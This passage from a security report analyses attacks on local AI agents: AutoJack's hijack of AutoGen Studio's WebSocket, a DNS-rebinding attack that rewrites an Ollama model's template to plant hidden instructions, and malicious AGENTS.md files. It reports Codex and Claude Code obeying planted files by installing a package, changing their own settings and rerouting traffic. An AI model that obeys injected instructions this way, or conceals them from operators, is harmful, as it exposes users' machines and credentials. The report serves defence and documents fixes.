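4. The script opens a WebSocket to AutoGen Studio on port 8081. The address it uses contains the attacker's command in encoded form.
5. AutoGen Studio decodes the command and runs it.

In the test, the command opened the Windows calculator within seconds. The page needed only the script, so an attacker could surround it with an ordinary article. The attacker would also need to know the port and path of the MCP connection, but both are the same in every default installation.

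The browser runs a page's script as part of displaying the page, so the attack didn't require the model to follow any injected instruction.

Prompt injection can still help the attacker at step 2, for example through a comment on a news site that leads the agent to the attacker's page. Opening a link looks harmless, so getting an agent to do it is probably easier than getting it to do something plainly damaging, though Microsoft didn't measure this. The company says its own injection filter, Prompt Shields, may catch the text that sends the agent to the page but doesn't intercept the script.

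Microsoft states that the AutoGen Studio process launched the calculator, not the agent or its browser. The command therefore ran with the developer's permissions, outside the sandbox where Chromium normally runs a page's scripts. An approval prompt for shell commands wouldn't have helped, because the agent only opened a page.

### Three weaknesses in one connection

Microsoft presents the attack as a chain of three weaknesses, in this order.

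| Protection | Why it didn't stop the attack |
|---|---|
| An Origin check that permits only `http://127.0.0.1` and `http://localhost` | By Microsoft's account, a page in the agent's browser passes the check |
| A login | The login component skipped MCP connections |
| A limit on which programs an MCP connection can start | AutoGen Studio had no such limit |

The login failed because the code for MCP connections never checked whether the user was logged in. The component that checks logins can't handle WebSockets in the same way as ordinary requests, so AutoGen's developers made it skip them and planned for the WebSocket code to do its own check. Turning on any of AutoGen Studio's three kinds of login protected the ordinary HTTP interface but left the MCP connection open. A developer who had set up a login would have had no reason to suspect this.

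A working login would have been a good defence here. Schneider's *Cross-Site WebSocket Hijacking (CSWSH)* describes an attack that, like CSRF, relies on the victim's existing login. An agent's headless browser often has its own profile without the user's cookies, in which case a hostile page would have had no login to use. The same page in the developer's everyday browser might have had one.

### Whether the Origin check really failed

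Microsoft explains the failed Origin check by saying that anything the agent's browser loads inherits the "localhost identity" of the machine. This doesn't match how browsers normally work. When a page from `attacker.example` opens a connection, the browser puts that name in the Origin header, whether a person or an agent opened the page and whichever computer the browser runs on. A server that compared the header with the two permitted values would have refused the connection.

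Microsoft's post suggests two other explanations. One is that the list of permitted origins may have belonged to AutoGen Studio's CORS settings, which don't restrict WebSockets. The post classifies the weakness under the standard category "Missing Origin Validation in WebSockets", and the connection code it prints contains no Origin check. The other is that the researchers may have served the hostile page from the test computer, since they call their demonstration a local proof of concept. In that case the header would have named localhost. The post doesn't show the header that the browser sent, so readers can't tell which explanation is correct.

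Who was at risk depends on whether AutoGen Studio had a working Origin check. If it didn't, a page in the developer's own browser could have sent the same request without an agent. If the check worked, a request from a remote site's page should have failed in both the developer's browser and the agent's.

An Origin check that accepts localhost on any port can still fail when an agent browses on the same machine. If a coding agent downloads a stranger's project, starts its preview server and opens the preview to see whether it works, the project's scripts come from localhost and the check will accept their requests. A person could make the same mistake, but coding agents do this work routinely. Requiring the exact port of the control server's own web page would block these requests.

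The check also fails if the server looks at the network address of the connection instead of the Origin header. Every browser on the computer then passes, as ClawJacked showed. If the agent has a tool that runs code, an attacker who gets the model to run malicious code can use it to open a WebSocket without a browser and forge the header.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-59950* (2026) describes a flaw in MCP's official Python kit, whose old WebSocket component accepted connections without checking the Host or Origin header. The kit had settings for checking these headers, but they applied only to its other types of connection. AutoGen Studio used its own connection code, so this was a separate flaw.

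### Which versions contained the flaw

Microsoft says the vulnerable code never appeared in a release on PyPI, the public index that Python's `pip` tool installs packages from. Its researchers inspected the stable version, 0.4.2.2, and found no MCP connection in it. The Hacker News (2026), however, found the vulnerable code in two pre-releases on PyPI.

| Version of AutoGen Studio | Status in June 2026 |
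|---|---|
| 0.4.2.2, the stable release | Not affected |
| 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, pre-releases | Vulnerable, with no fixed release on PyPI |
| Built from GitHub after the MCP feature arrived and before commit b047730 | Vulnerable |
| Built from GitHub at commit b047730 or later | Fixed |

Microsoft's statement is therefore true of the stable release but not of PyPI as a whole. The post also contradicts itself, because it attributes the faulty login code to "the version on PyPI" but then reports that a search of 0.4.2.2 found no mention of the MCP path that appears in this code. One of the researchers may have been looking at a pre-release, which would explain the contradiction.

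Probably few people were at risk, because `pip` installs a pre-release only when the user asks for one. The Hacker News writes that Microsoft reported no real attacks. Microsoft published searches that companies can run in its Defender software to find shells and download tools that AutoGen Studio started. As written, the searches cover the previous 30 days, so anyone who ran a vulnerable version before then would have to extend the period.

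AutoGen's commit log dates the fix to 11 March 2026, more than three months before the disclosure. The web client now sends the command in a POST request, which goes through the login check. AutoGen Studio stores the command under a random identifier that the WebSocket connection must supply. A script can no longer put a command in the WebSocket's address.

The fix is weaker for developers who leave the login off, because the POST request then needs no credentials. A hostile page would presumably still have to read the reply to learn the identifier, and the same-origin policy should prevent that unless the server's CORS settings allow it. Microsoft recommends limiting the programs that an MCP connection can start, but doesn't mention such a limit in its description of the fix.

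People with a pre-release may wait a long time for a fixed one. According to AutoGen's introduction, volunteers now manage the project, responses may be limited, and new projects should use another Microsoft framework. The change history has no commits between 4 October 2025 and the March fix. Users with a pre-release can build the current code from GitHub, or go back to 0.4.2.2 if they don't need MCP.

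### When the agent chooses the pages

A cautious user can lower the risk of an attack through their own browser by avoiding unfamiliar links, closing the agent before browsing, or denying websites permission to contact local services. These precautions don't help when the agent does the browsing, because the control server is often running at the time and an agent researching a question may open dozens of pages that its user never sees.

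Any link the agent follows can begin the attack, as can a redirect from a page that looked safe. The attacker may not even need a site, because many legitimate pages load scripts from advertising networks and other outside companies, and a hostile script among them would also run in the agent's browser. Telling the agent to visit only reputable sites therefore reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

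The permission prompt is also less dependable in a headless browser. Microsoft's researchers probably never encountered the prompt, because they must have found the flaw before the March fix and Chrome's prompt didn't cover WebSockets until April. A newer browser may block the connection, but because nobody is watching a headless browser to answer the prompt, a developer may grant permission in advance so that the agent doesn't get stuck. Browser automation tools also tend to install their own copy of Chromium, which can stay out of date after the user's normal browser updates.

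For simple reading tasks, a developer can give the agent a tool that downloads a page's text without running its scripts. AutoJack can't start in such a tool because the page's scripts never run. An attacker could still inject an instruction to fetch a localhost address, but the model would have to obey it. Many sites show little or nothing without scripts, however, and the agent can't click buttons or fill in forms.

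### Giving the browser its own network

The more general remedy is to run the agent's browser where it can't reach the control server. The Hacker News advises keeping the two on separate machines or, if they must share one, in separate containers or virtual machines (simulated computers with their own operating systems). A container normally has its own localhost, so a script inside it that connects to port 8081 on localhost reaches the container's own port, where nothing is listening. The attack then fails even if the control server has no login or Origin check.

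What the developer isolates makes a large difference, because AutoGen Studio runs the command and the browser only delivers it.

| Set-up | Can the page reach AutoGen Studio? | What the attacker's command can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Everything under the developer's account | Yes | The developer's files and credentials |
| Only the browser under a separate account | Yes, because all accounts share localhost | The developer's files and credentials |
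| AutoGen Studio under a restricted account | Yes | Whatever that account can read |
| Browser and AutoGen Studio together in one container | Yes | The contents of the container |
| Browser in its own container, with access to the host blocked | No | Nothing, because the command never starts |

Microsoft lists a different user account, a container and a virtual machine as ways to keep the agent's browsing separate from the developer's identity. The table shows why these aren't interchangeable. Running the browser under a separate account protects the developer's files from a flaw in the browser, but it doesn't block the route that AutoJack uses.

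Microsoft also recommends a firewall rule that blocks outside traffic to port 8081. This stops other computers, but AutoJack's request comes from the same computer. Another recommendation is to put AutoGen Studio behind a reverse proxy, a server that checks logins before passing requests on. This works only if the browser can't bypass the proxy and connect to port 8081 directly.

Programs in a container may still be able to reach services on the host. Docker, the most common container software, has an option that makes a container share the host's network, including its localhost. Docker Desktop also provides a special name that programs in a container can use to reach the host's services. The developer needs to leave network sharing off and add a firewall rule that blocks connections from the browser's container to the host. Blocking the home or office network as well would keep hostile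 pages away from routers and other devices. The agent program can still connect into the container to control the browser, since that connection runs in the other direction.

The drawback is mostly inconvenience. A container or virtual machine takes memory and time to set up, and the agent needs a shared folder for any file it downloads or uploads. AutoGen's developers accepted a similar inconvenience in September 2025, when they made a Docker container the default place to run code that an agent writes, but that default doesn't cover the browser.

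Separating the browser affects coding agents most, because they often use it to test an application running on the developer's localhost, which a separated browser can't open. The developer can permit a connection to the application's port alone, but a hostile page could then reach the unfinished application. Running the application inside the browser's container avoids that exception, but the developer has to install everything the application needs there, and pages the agent visits could reach any test data or keys in the container.

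## A web page that could rewrite a local model's template: NVIDIA NemoClaw and Ollama

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs the agent in a container, which limits what a hijacked agent can do to the computer. But it left the model server outside the container. In August 2026, Oasis Security showed that a web page could reach this server and alter the model's chat template, which added the attacker's instructions to the agent's conversations.

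### Why the model server sat outside the sandbox

NemoClaw is an open-source tool that installs agents such as OpenClaw inside OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe it as an early preview, available since 16 March 2026. OpenShell runs each sandbox in a Docker container and restricts the agent's access to files, network connections and processes.

NemoClaw uses Ollama for local models by default. It looks for Ollama on the host and can install or start it there. This is practical because many users already have Ollama and large model files that other programs also use. OpenShell intercepts the agent's requests to the model and forwards them, so the agent never connects to the Ollama server directly.

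A container has its own localhost, so on Linux a request from inside it can't reach a server that listens only on the host's 127.0.0.1. Itach and Luz (2026) explain in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, Oasis's report on the attack, that NemoClaw got around this by starting Ollama on 0.0.0.0. An early edition of NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server* told Linux users who had started Ollama themselves to use the same setting.

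During installation, NemoClaw printed "Using Ollama on localhost:11434". Ollama was reachable at that address, but a user could easily conclude that it was reachable only there.

### The 2024 flaw and the check that followed

Ollama has no login, and before version 0.1.29 it had no defence against DNS rebinding either. Doussot showed in 2024 that a web page could use this flaw, CVE-2024-28224, to steal files:

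1. After rebinding, the page told Ollama to create a model and named a file on the victim's computer as the model's adapter, a small set of extra weights. Ollama didn't check that the file contained weights, so any file Ollama could read would do.
2. Ollama accepted a web address as part of a model's name. The page used the address of the attacker's server, then told Ollama to upload the new model.
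3. Ollama sent the stolen file to that server along with the rest of the model. To save time, the server falsely replied that it already had the model's weights, which are several gigabytes in size.

Doussot rated the risk as high, but the flaw's entry in a vulnerability database, *CVE-2024-28224* (2024), gives it a medium score of 6.6. The entry mentions chatting with models, deleting them and exhausting the computer's resources, but not stealing files.

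Ollama's developers fixed the code on 8 March 2024, the day they received the report, and released version 0.1.29 six days later. Luz told The Hacker News that they introduced Ollama's Host check in response to this disclosure. The server then had two checks, which work like this in simplified form:

```
when a request arrives:
    if Ollama listens only on localhost:
        refuse it unless Host is a known local name
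    if the request has an Origin header:
        refuse it unless Origin is a permitted site or matches Host
    carry out the request
```

The first condition is the weak point because, when Ollama listens on 0.0.0.0, it skips the Host check and still lacks the login that Doussot had recommended for such servers.

The developers probably skipped the Host check there because other computers may address the server by names it can't know in advance. But NemoClaw's sandbox reached Ollama at `host.openshell.internal`, and Ollama treats any name ending in `.internal` as local, so the check could probably have stayed on without blocking NemoClaw's own traffic.

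### From a page visit to an altered template

The table shows how the two checks treat requests from different places.

| Source of the request | Host header | Origin header | Ollama on 127.0.0.1 | Ollama on 0.0.0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's page, sent straight to localhost | `127.0.0.1:11434` | The attacker's domain | The cross-site check refuses it | The cross-site check refuses it |
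| The attacker's page, after DNS rebinding | The attacker's domain | The attacker's domain | The Host check refuses it | Ollama accepts it |
| A program on another device in the network | The computer's network address | None | The program can't connect | Ollama accepts it |
| The sandbox | `host.openshell.internal:11434` | None | On Linux, the sandbox can't connect | Ollama accepts it |

After rebinding, the cross-site check accepts the page's request because its Origin and Host match. The attack on NemoClaw went as follows:

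1. The victim opens a page on the attacker's domain. The attacker serves it on port 11434, the port that Ollama uses.
2. The attacker's DNS server changes the domain's address to 127.0.0.1.
3. The page's script requests the list of installed models from Ollama and reads the template of the model it wants to alter.
4. The script adds the attacker's text to this template. It sends the result to Ollama's model-creation interface under the model's existing name, and Ollama overwrites the old version.
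5. When the agent next sends a request, Ollama formats it with the altered template.

Doussot's 2024 attack had already aimed DNS rebinding at a local model server without a login, using the same interface to read files. Oasis added a lasting change to the model behind an agent. In Expert Insights' *NVIDIA NemoClaw AI Agent Flaw* (2026), Randolph Barr, head of information security at the company Cequence, instead said the new part was aiming DNS rebinding at such a server.

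Once the page had access, it could also run prompts on the victim's graphics card, delete models or fill the disk with new ones. If the victim was signed in to ollama.com, the page could upload models under their account.

A newer browser may block the attack under the recent restrictions on web pages' access to localhost.

### How the attacker's text reaches every conversation

Itach and Luz first considered changing the model's built-in system prompt, which Ollama stores along with the template. This works against someone who chats with the model through `ollama run`, but not against OpenClaw, which sends its own system prompt with each request, overriding the built-in one.

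The template applies to whatever the agent sends. In simplified form, the altered version does this:

```
for each message in messages:
    write the opening marker for message.role
    write message.content
    if message.role is system:
        write the attacker's text
    write the closing marker
```

The attacker adds only the two lines that begin with the condition. The model receives the agent's system message and the attacker's text inside one pair of markers, so the addition looks like part of the developer's instructions. The rest of the template, including the part that describes the agent's tools, works as before, so the agent doesn't break.

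Ollama stores the template on disk as part of the model and uses it to format new conversations too. Replacing the agent's system prompt doesn't remove the attacker's text, because the template adds it to the new prompt.

Itach and Luz write that the change also affects people who use the model from the command line. The template they describe does so only if the conversation contains a system message, either from the user's program or from the model's built-in prompt. An attacker could easily remove that limitation by adding the text elsewhere, and could also make the text appear only after a trigger phrase, as in the backdoored templates distributed in model files.

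Those files only harm a victim who chooses the attacker's copy of a model. Here, a victim can download the genuine model from its publisher and check that its template matches the original, and a web page they open a week later can still rewrite that template.

### What the operator can see

Luz told Expert Insights that the change sits "one layer beneath anything a guardrail or an operator can see". That is true of someone who watches only the agent. The agent program builds its messages as usual and Ollama adds the attacker's text later, so a log of the agent's requests contains none of that text.

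But an operator who looks at Ollama itself can read the template, just as the attacker's page did.

| Where the operator looks | What they find |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings and system prompt | No change |
| A log of the agent's requests to the model | No change |
| The model's name and capabilities | No change |
| The model's ID and modification date in `ollama list` | Both should be new, but an ordinary update changes them too |
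| The output of `ollama show --template` | The attacker's text |

Asking the agent whether someone has changed its template is unlikely to produce a reliable answer. The model receives only the text the template produces, and the attacker's addition could include an instruction to deny the change.

### What Oasis demonstrated and what it inferred

In Oasis's video, the researchers send a simple prompt to an OpenClaw agent in a NemoClaw sandbox and get a normal answer. They then open the malicious page, which collects Ollama's version, the installed models, the computer's hostname and its Ollama public key, then alters the template. The altered template contains an instruction to add a marker, and when the researchers repeat the prompt, the marker appears in the answer. Luz told The Hacker News that they tested the full chain on macOS with Firefox, against a vulnerable version of NemoClaw.

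This shows that a page visit could change what the agent's model reads and that the model obeyed a harmless instruction. Itach and Luz also list more serious consequences, which they don't demonstrate:

- The agent could write code with hidden vulnerabilities.
- It could stop warning the user about security problems.
- It could recommend software packages or web addresses that the attacker controls.
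- It could send conversations or files to the attacker, if the sandbox lets it contact his server.

All four are plausible, but their success would depend on the instruction and the model. Fogel and colleagues' template backdoors controlled some models far better than others, and a model that adds a marker to its answer won't necessarily complete a theft that takes several steps. Still, an attacker who controls the template gets many chances, because the instruction is present every time the agent works.

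As of 25 August, nobody had reported a real attack. The flaw later received a CVE number, and OpenCVE's entry for it, *CVE-2026-65105* (2026), shows that it is not on the US government's list of flaws with confirmed exploitation.

### Why a sandbox around the agent wasn't enough

The page changed a model on the host, and the effects reached the agent through the connection it used for every answer, without breaking OpenShell's sandbox. Even a perfect sandbox couldn't have stopped this while the agent relied on a server that strangers could alter.

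The sandbox also helped create the flaw, because Ollama had to listen on 0.0.0.0 only so that a container could reach it. Someone who ran OpenClaw directly on the host could have left Ollama on 127.0.0.1, with the Host check on. That is a weak reason to go without a sandbox, though, because they would have lacked its protection against other attacks.

OpenShell did limit the damage. In the January attack on OpenClaw, the attacker could turn off the agent's container and run a command on the computer. An agent with a poisoned template stays inside NemoClaw's sandbox, where OpenShell's rules restrict which files it can open and which sites it can contact, regardless of the model's output.

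But people give agents access to things outside the sandbox because the agents would be of little use without it. A coding agent may be able to change a company's source code, start its automated builds and post in its chat channels. The sandbox allows these actions because they use connections the owner has approved. Luz therefore argues that the potential damage depends on the agent's permissions and not on its isolation, though isolation also helps, since OpenShell's network rules can keep a hijacked agent from contacting the attacker. A developer can reduce the risk considerably by having a person approve the agent's proposed code changes.

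### Other devices on the same network

A guest's laptop or a compromised camera on the same network could send Ollama the same request to overwrite a model directly, without DNS rebinding. The owner wouldn't have to open a web page, and browser permissions wouldn't prevent the attack.

NVIDIA's severity rating seems to cover this direct route. stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), which reproduces the vulnerability record, lists the attack as coming from an adjacent network and needing no user action. An attack through a web page would normally count as coming from any network and needing the user to open the page.

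The record also rates the effect on integrity, meaning an attacker's ability to change data, as "none", although Oasis showed that an attacker could overwrite a model's template. NVIDIA's description mentions only information disclosure and denial of service. Rating integrity as "high" would raise the score slightly, from 8.1 to 8.8, but a company that reads only the record might restart its server and never check its models.

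### A public warning five months earlier

NVIDIA's developers had discussed the danger publicly well before Oasis published its report. On 31 March 2026, a contributor, fdzdev, proposed that NemoClaw start Ollama on 127.0.0.1. In *fix(security): bind Ollama to localhost instead of 0.0.0.0* (2026), fdzdev warned that the existing setting exposed Ollama to the whole local network and made DNS rebinding possible. The proposal cited an NVIDIA bug number, so the company had probably already recorded the problem.

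Another developer, cv, replied that the change might stop containers from reaching Ollama on Linux. NemoClaw's error messages, documentation and tests all assumed that Ollama had to listen on 0.0.0.0. After further work, fdzdev agreed and limited the change to macOS, where Docker Desktop can pass a container's connection on to the host's localhost. The narrower change would have left Ollama exposed on Linux.

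On 15 April, Prekshi Vyas of NVIDIA committed a solution that worked for both. Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1, and a small proxy on port 11435 forwards requests from containers to it if they include a secret token. The proxy listens on every interface, so other devices can still connect to it, but they can't alter a model without the token, which a malicious web page also lacks. The agent doesn't need the token, because OpenShell adds it to requests after they leave the sandbox.

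The proxy at first made an exception for health checks, according to a later edition of NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server*. Anyone who could connect could list the installed models without the token. NVIDIA has since removed this exception.

### Which versions and systems were affected

On 25 August, the day Oasis published its findings, The Hacker News reported that the flaw had no CVE number, and Expert Insights found no bulletin from NVIDIA. Both reports soon went out of date, because NVIDIA published a bulletin that day and listed the flaw as CVE-2026-65105. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) confirms the date but describes the affected releases of NemoClaw and OpenShell only as "multiple versions".

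NVIDIA's bulletin and Luz disagree about which version fixed the flaw. Luz told The Hacker News that version 0.0.35 fixed it on both macOS and Linux. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), NVIDIA lists NemoClaw for Linux up to version 0.0.25 as affected, but also names 0.0.25 as the version with the fix, in code change f06796ff3. Some copies of 0.0.25 may therefore lack the fix, and eSecurity Planet sensibly advises checking for the code change itself.

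Both could be right if NVIDIA fixed the problem in stages. A later edition of NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server* adds that NemoClaw resets Ollama to localhost when systemd, which manages background services on most Linux systems, starts it. An earlier release may have introduced the proxy but missed such cases. This is only a guess, and it wouldn't explain the later version number for macOS, which doesn't use systemd. The bulletin doesn't list macOS, although Oasis ran its test on macOS.

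The problem took longer to fix on Windows. Many Windows users run NemoClaw in the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which lets Linux programs run on Windows, but run Ollama on Windows itself. In August, NemoClaw still set Ollama to listen on 0.0.0.0 for this setup and didn't use the proxy. Luz said that version 0.0.34 had added the Windows installation with a warning and that no fix existed.

The late November edition of NVIDIA's *Set Up Ollama* for Hermes, another agent that NemoClaw can run, describes a safer arrangement. NemoClaw now starts Ollama on 127.0.0.1 on Windows too, and Docker Desktop carries the connection from the container. NemoClaw also sends Ollama a test request with a false Host header, and won't use that copy if it accepts the request.

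| System | NVIDIA's bulletin, as reported by eSecurity Planet | Luz, on 25 August | NVIDIA's documentation in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Affected up to 0.0.25, fixed by a code change in 0.0.25 | Fixed in 0.0.35 | Ollama on localhost, behind a proxy that requires a token |
| macOS | Not listed | Fixed in 0.0.35 | The same as on Linux |
| Windows, with Ollama on the Windows host | Not listed | A warning but no fix | Ollama on localhost, with a test of the Host check |

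Anyone who updates can ignore the disagreement, because the latest release in late October was already 0.0.138. Anyone who can't update should treat every version before 0.0.35 as vulnerable. Windows users should check which network address Ollama listens on, whatever NemoClaw version they have.

Updating NemoClaw may not be enough. NVIDIA describes the reset to localhost as part of onboarding, NemoClaw's set-up process, so users should run `nemoclaw onboard` again after an update. The fix also covers only how NemoClaw sets up Ollama. In August, Ollama's instructions for NemoClaw still advised people to make Ollama listen on 0.0.0.0 inside WSL or a container. Anyone who does this for another program has the same problem, even if they have never installed NemoClaw.

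### Finding and removing an altered template

Updating NemoClaw fixes the flaw but doesn't repair a model that was already altered. During onboarding, NemoClaw offers the models already installed on the host, so an altered one can remain in use after the update. Rebuilding the sandbox doesn't repair the model either, because it is stored on the host, outside the sandbox.

The first step is to close the connection, because an attacker could otherwise alter the model again after the owner has cleaned it. The owner can check where Ollama listens with `ss -ltn` on Linux, `lsof -nP -iTCP:11434 -sTCP:LISTEN` on macOS or `netstat -an` on Windows. The address next to port 11434 should be 127.0.0.1. If it is 0.0.0.0 or an asterisk, the owner should set `OLLAMA_HOST` to `127.0.0.1:11434`, restart Ollama and run NemoClaw's onboarding again.

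The owner can then check the models:

1. Run `ollama list` and look for unfamiliar models or recent modification dates.
2. Print each model's template with `ollama show --template` and the model's name. The page could alter any installed model, so checking only the agent's current one isn't enough.
3. Compare the template with the one on the model's page in Ollama's library, or with a fresh download on another computer. The publisher's Jinja2 template won't match line by line, because Ollama uses a different language.
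4. Read any difference closely, particularly sentences in the part that handles system messages.
5. Delete an altered model with `ollama rm`, download it again with `ollama pull` and print the template once more.

Someone who built their own version of a model should check the base model, then rebuild from the original settings file, because copying the settings from the installed version would also copy the attacker's text. Running `ollama show --system` is also worthwhile, because the same page could have changed the built-in system prompt, which still affects programs that don't send their own.

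If a template did contain foreign instructions, replacing it removes them but doesn't undo what the agent already did. OpenClaw keeps memory files and scheduled tasks, and either could contain something the agent wrote under the attacker's influence. The owner should review these, along with any code the agent changed and any software it installed, and replace any credentials the agent could have sent elsewhere. The model's modification date gives a rough idea of how far back to look, unless the attacker or an update changed the model more than once.

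Saving a copy of each template after a clean download makes later checks much quicker. eSecurity Planet recommends keeping such known-good copies, and a short script could compare them with Ollama's current templates every day. The copies should be stored where neither the agent nor Ollama can write.

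## What the cases share, how the attacks changed, and which defences work

The attack on NemoClaw began with a web page and ended with an altered template, so it used two of the three main entry points. Most other cases used only one. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported a further case, in which a malicious file named AGENTS.md was found in a customer's Downloads folder. Developers use files with this name to give coding agents standing instructions. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the file targeted OpenAI's Codex and contained an instruction to install a malicious software package.

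| Case | Entry point | What the victim does | Must the model obey injected text? | Result | Does it last? | Evidence of real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-cpp-python (2024), SGLang (2026) | Template | Runs a downloaded model | No | Code runs on the host | If the code installs itself | None confirmed |
| Template backdoors (2025–2026) | Template | Runs an altered copy of a model | Yes, as system text | False answers, theft, malicious code | As long as the file is in use | Two campaigns found, no confirmed victims |
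| Rules File Backdoor (2025) | Content | Uses an agent on a shared project | Yes | Malicious script in the project | Until someone removes it | Demonstration only |
| OpenClaw's logs (2026) | Content | Asks the agent to read its logs | Yes | Unproven, since the agent gave a warning | While the log exists | Demonstration only |
| ClawHub skills (2026) | Content | Installs an add-on | Sometimes | Password theft, remote control | Yes | Hundreds of malicious skills, number of victims unknown |
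| Comet calendar invitation (2026) | Content | Asks the agent to accept a meeting | Yes | Theft of local files | No | Demonstration only |
| AGENTS.md in Downloads (2026) | Content | Starts an agent in that folder | Yes | Malicious package, changed settings | Yes | One file found and stopped |
| MCP Inspector (2025) | Local connection | Opens a web page | No | Code runs on the host | If the code installs itself | None reported |
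| OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253 | Local connection | Opens a web page | No | Control of the agent and host | The token works until replaced | Unconfirmed |
| ClawJacked (2026) | Local connection | Opens a web page | No | Control of the agent | Trusted device and scheduled jobs remain | Unconfirmed |
| Cline Kanban (2026) | Local connection | Opens a web page | Yes, as the user's own request | The agent runs a command | If the command installs something | Demonstration only |
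| AutoJack (2026) | Local connection | Sends an agent to a web page | No | Code runs on the host | If the code installs itself | None reported |
| NemoClaw (2026) | Local connection, then template | Opens a web page | Only for the later effects | Altered model | Until someone replaces the template | None reported |

### Trust based on location

In most of these cases, a program trusted input because of its location. Inference servers ran whatever template came inside the model file. Models gave the most weight to text in the system position, regardless of who put it there. OpenClaw's gateway didn't count failed password attempts from 127.0.0.1. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. A website can save a file to that folder without the user clicking anything or granting permission.

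It is reasonable to trust something because of its location if only trusted people can put things there, but the developers overlooked others who could. Anyone can edit a template and upload the model again, and any web page can make a browser connect to localhost. Duma points out in *Private by Design or Exposed by Default* that turning a language model into a local service exposes it to the attacks that local services already faced. After the Cline disclosure, Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told Infosecurity Magazine that updating Cline closed only one exposure and that the real job was to audit every AI tool that listens for local connections.

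The malicious skills on ClawHub don't fit this description as well. Their users deliberately installed them, so the mistake was to trust the publisher.

### What a patch can fix

Once MCP Inspector required a token, the old request failed every time, but nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore malicious instructions in a file it reads. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the companies have no bug to patch in the AGENTS.md attack, because agents are supposed to follow such files.

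In Forever's own tests, Codex installed the package in more than 90% of attempts when the researchers opened the agent in the Downloads folder and gave it any task. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The file was 13 kilobytes long and read like dull engineering guidelines. Codex refused a short request to install a package, but the file's length and tone overcame that resistance.

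For Anthropic's Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, which asked the agent to send its traffic through a server that supposedly belonged to the user's company. The agent did so in about half the tests. The server then received the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account. The researchers found Claude much harder to fool, but the two success rates come from different attacks, so they don't measure how much safer one agent is than the other.

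Developers can still limit the harm an agent does when it obeys malicious instructions, as Perplexity did when it stopped Comet's agent from opening local files. Codex changed its own settings before installing the package, and OpenAI could require a person to approve such changes. A template backdoor is also easier to remove than a model's general tendency to follow instructions, because the user can replace the altered template.

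### From the host to the agent and its model

Two software flaws from 2024 exposed the computer itself. A malicious template could run code through llama-cpp-python, and a web page could steal files through Ollama. The MCP Inspector attack of 2025 also ran a command on the host. Prompt injection was already familiar by then, and Debenedetti and colleagues had tested it on agents in 2024. In 2025 Pillar Security demonstrated two less visible ways to give a model instructions: hiding text in rules files and putting conditional instructions in templates.

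The attacks through local connections that researchers published in early 2026 targeted the agent itself. Attackers want control of an agent because its owner has already connected it to services such as Slack. With only a command line, they would still have to find the logins. By August, researchers had shown that a web page could alter the model behind the agent. The AGENTS.md file reported in October had a similarly lasting effect. The settings Codex changed applied to the whole computer, so every later session ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened.

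Attacks on the host continued alongside these. SGLang repeated llama-cpp-python's mistake in 2026, and AutoJack ended with an ordinary command.

Many of the later attacks also combined several weaknesses. *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed by browsing untrusted websites* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes AutoJack as three minor vulnerabilities chained together, and the January attack on OpenClaw also joined several steps that were harmless on their own. One reason is that developers had closed the simpler routes. For example, Ollama's 2024 fix would have stopped the NemoClaw attack if NemoClaw hadn't made Ollama listen on 0.0.0.0. This is only a tendency, though, since Cline's task board had no login or origin check as late as May 2026, and new products will probably keep repeating old mistakes.

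### How much of the change comes from researchers

Most of the dates in this history are publication dates, so they partly reflect where researchers were looking. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026. Oasis Security alone found three of the table's six attacks through local connections, so the trend would look weaker if Oasis had studied something else that year.

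The real attacks (the skills on ClawHub, the altered models from Mir2k and timdedid, and the file in the Downloads folder) are less inventive. In each, attackers left a file where a person or an agent might pick it up, and most of the files led to conventional malware. The package named in the AGENTS.md file, `function-color`, was part of a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years, and the file was a new way to deliver it.

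No attack through a local connection has a confirmed victim. Attackers may prefer files, which they can publish once for thousands of people to download. Attacks through local connections may also be harder to detect. A malicious model stays in a public repository until a scanner finds it, but neither OpenClaw's old gateway nor Cline's server kept the records that would reveal an intruder. The lack of known victims is therefore better evidence that such attacks weren't widespread than that none took place.

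Attackers may also learn from published research, as the conditional templates of November 2026 suggest.

### How Local Network Access works

Local Network Access (LNA) is the draft standard under which browsers now ask the user for permission before a public page contacts a local service. It replaced an earlier plan, Private Network Access, in which the local server had to declare that it accepted requests from public sites. Van Ieperen writes that this requirement led to compatibility problems.

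The change has a drawback for local agents. Under the earlier plan, web pages could not have reached a server whose developer had never considered them. Now a user can give a page access with one click, even if the developer never meant the server to receive requests from web pages.

In simplified form, WICG's draft describes the following check, which treats internet addresses as the most public and loopback addresses as the least:

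```
when a page's request gets a new connection:
    if the page is secure and the request goes to its own origin:
        allow it
    if the target address is at least as public as the page's address:
        allow it
    if the page is not secure:
        refuse it
    follow the user's earlier decision, or ask for one
```

"Secure" here roughly means that the page was loaded over HTTPS. The browser checks the address it has actually connected to on every new connection, so an attacker can't hide the target by changing the address a domain name points to.

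The first rule doesn't help DNS rebinding attacks, even though the page appears to be contacting its own origin after rebinding. If the page is secure, the local service would have to present a valid certificate for the attacker's domain, which it doesn't have. If the page isn't secure, the rule doesn't apply and the browser refuses the request.

In Chrome 142, users saw a request for permission to "look for and connect to any device on your local network", according to the University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission*. Few people would have associated that with an agent on their own computer. QZ, a maker of printing software, shows its customers the Chrome 147 wording, which separates "other devices on your local network" from "other apps and services on this device". The second phrase is much clearer for someone who runs an agent.

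### Which browsers have it

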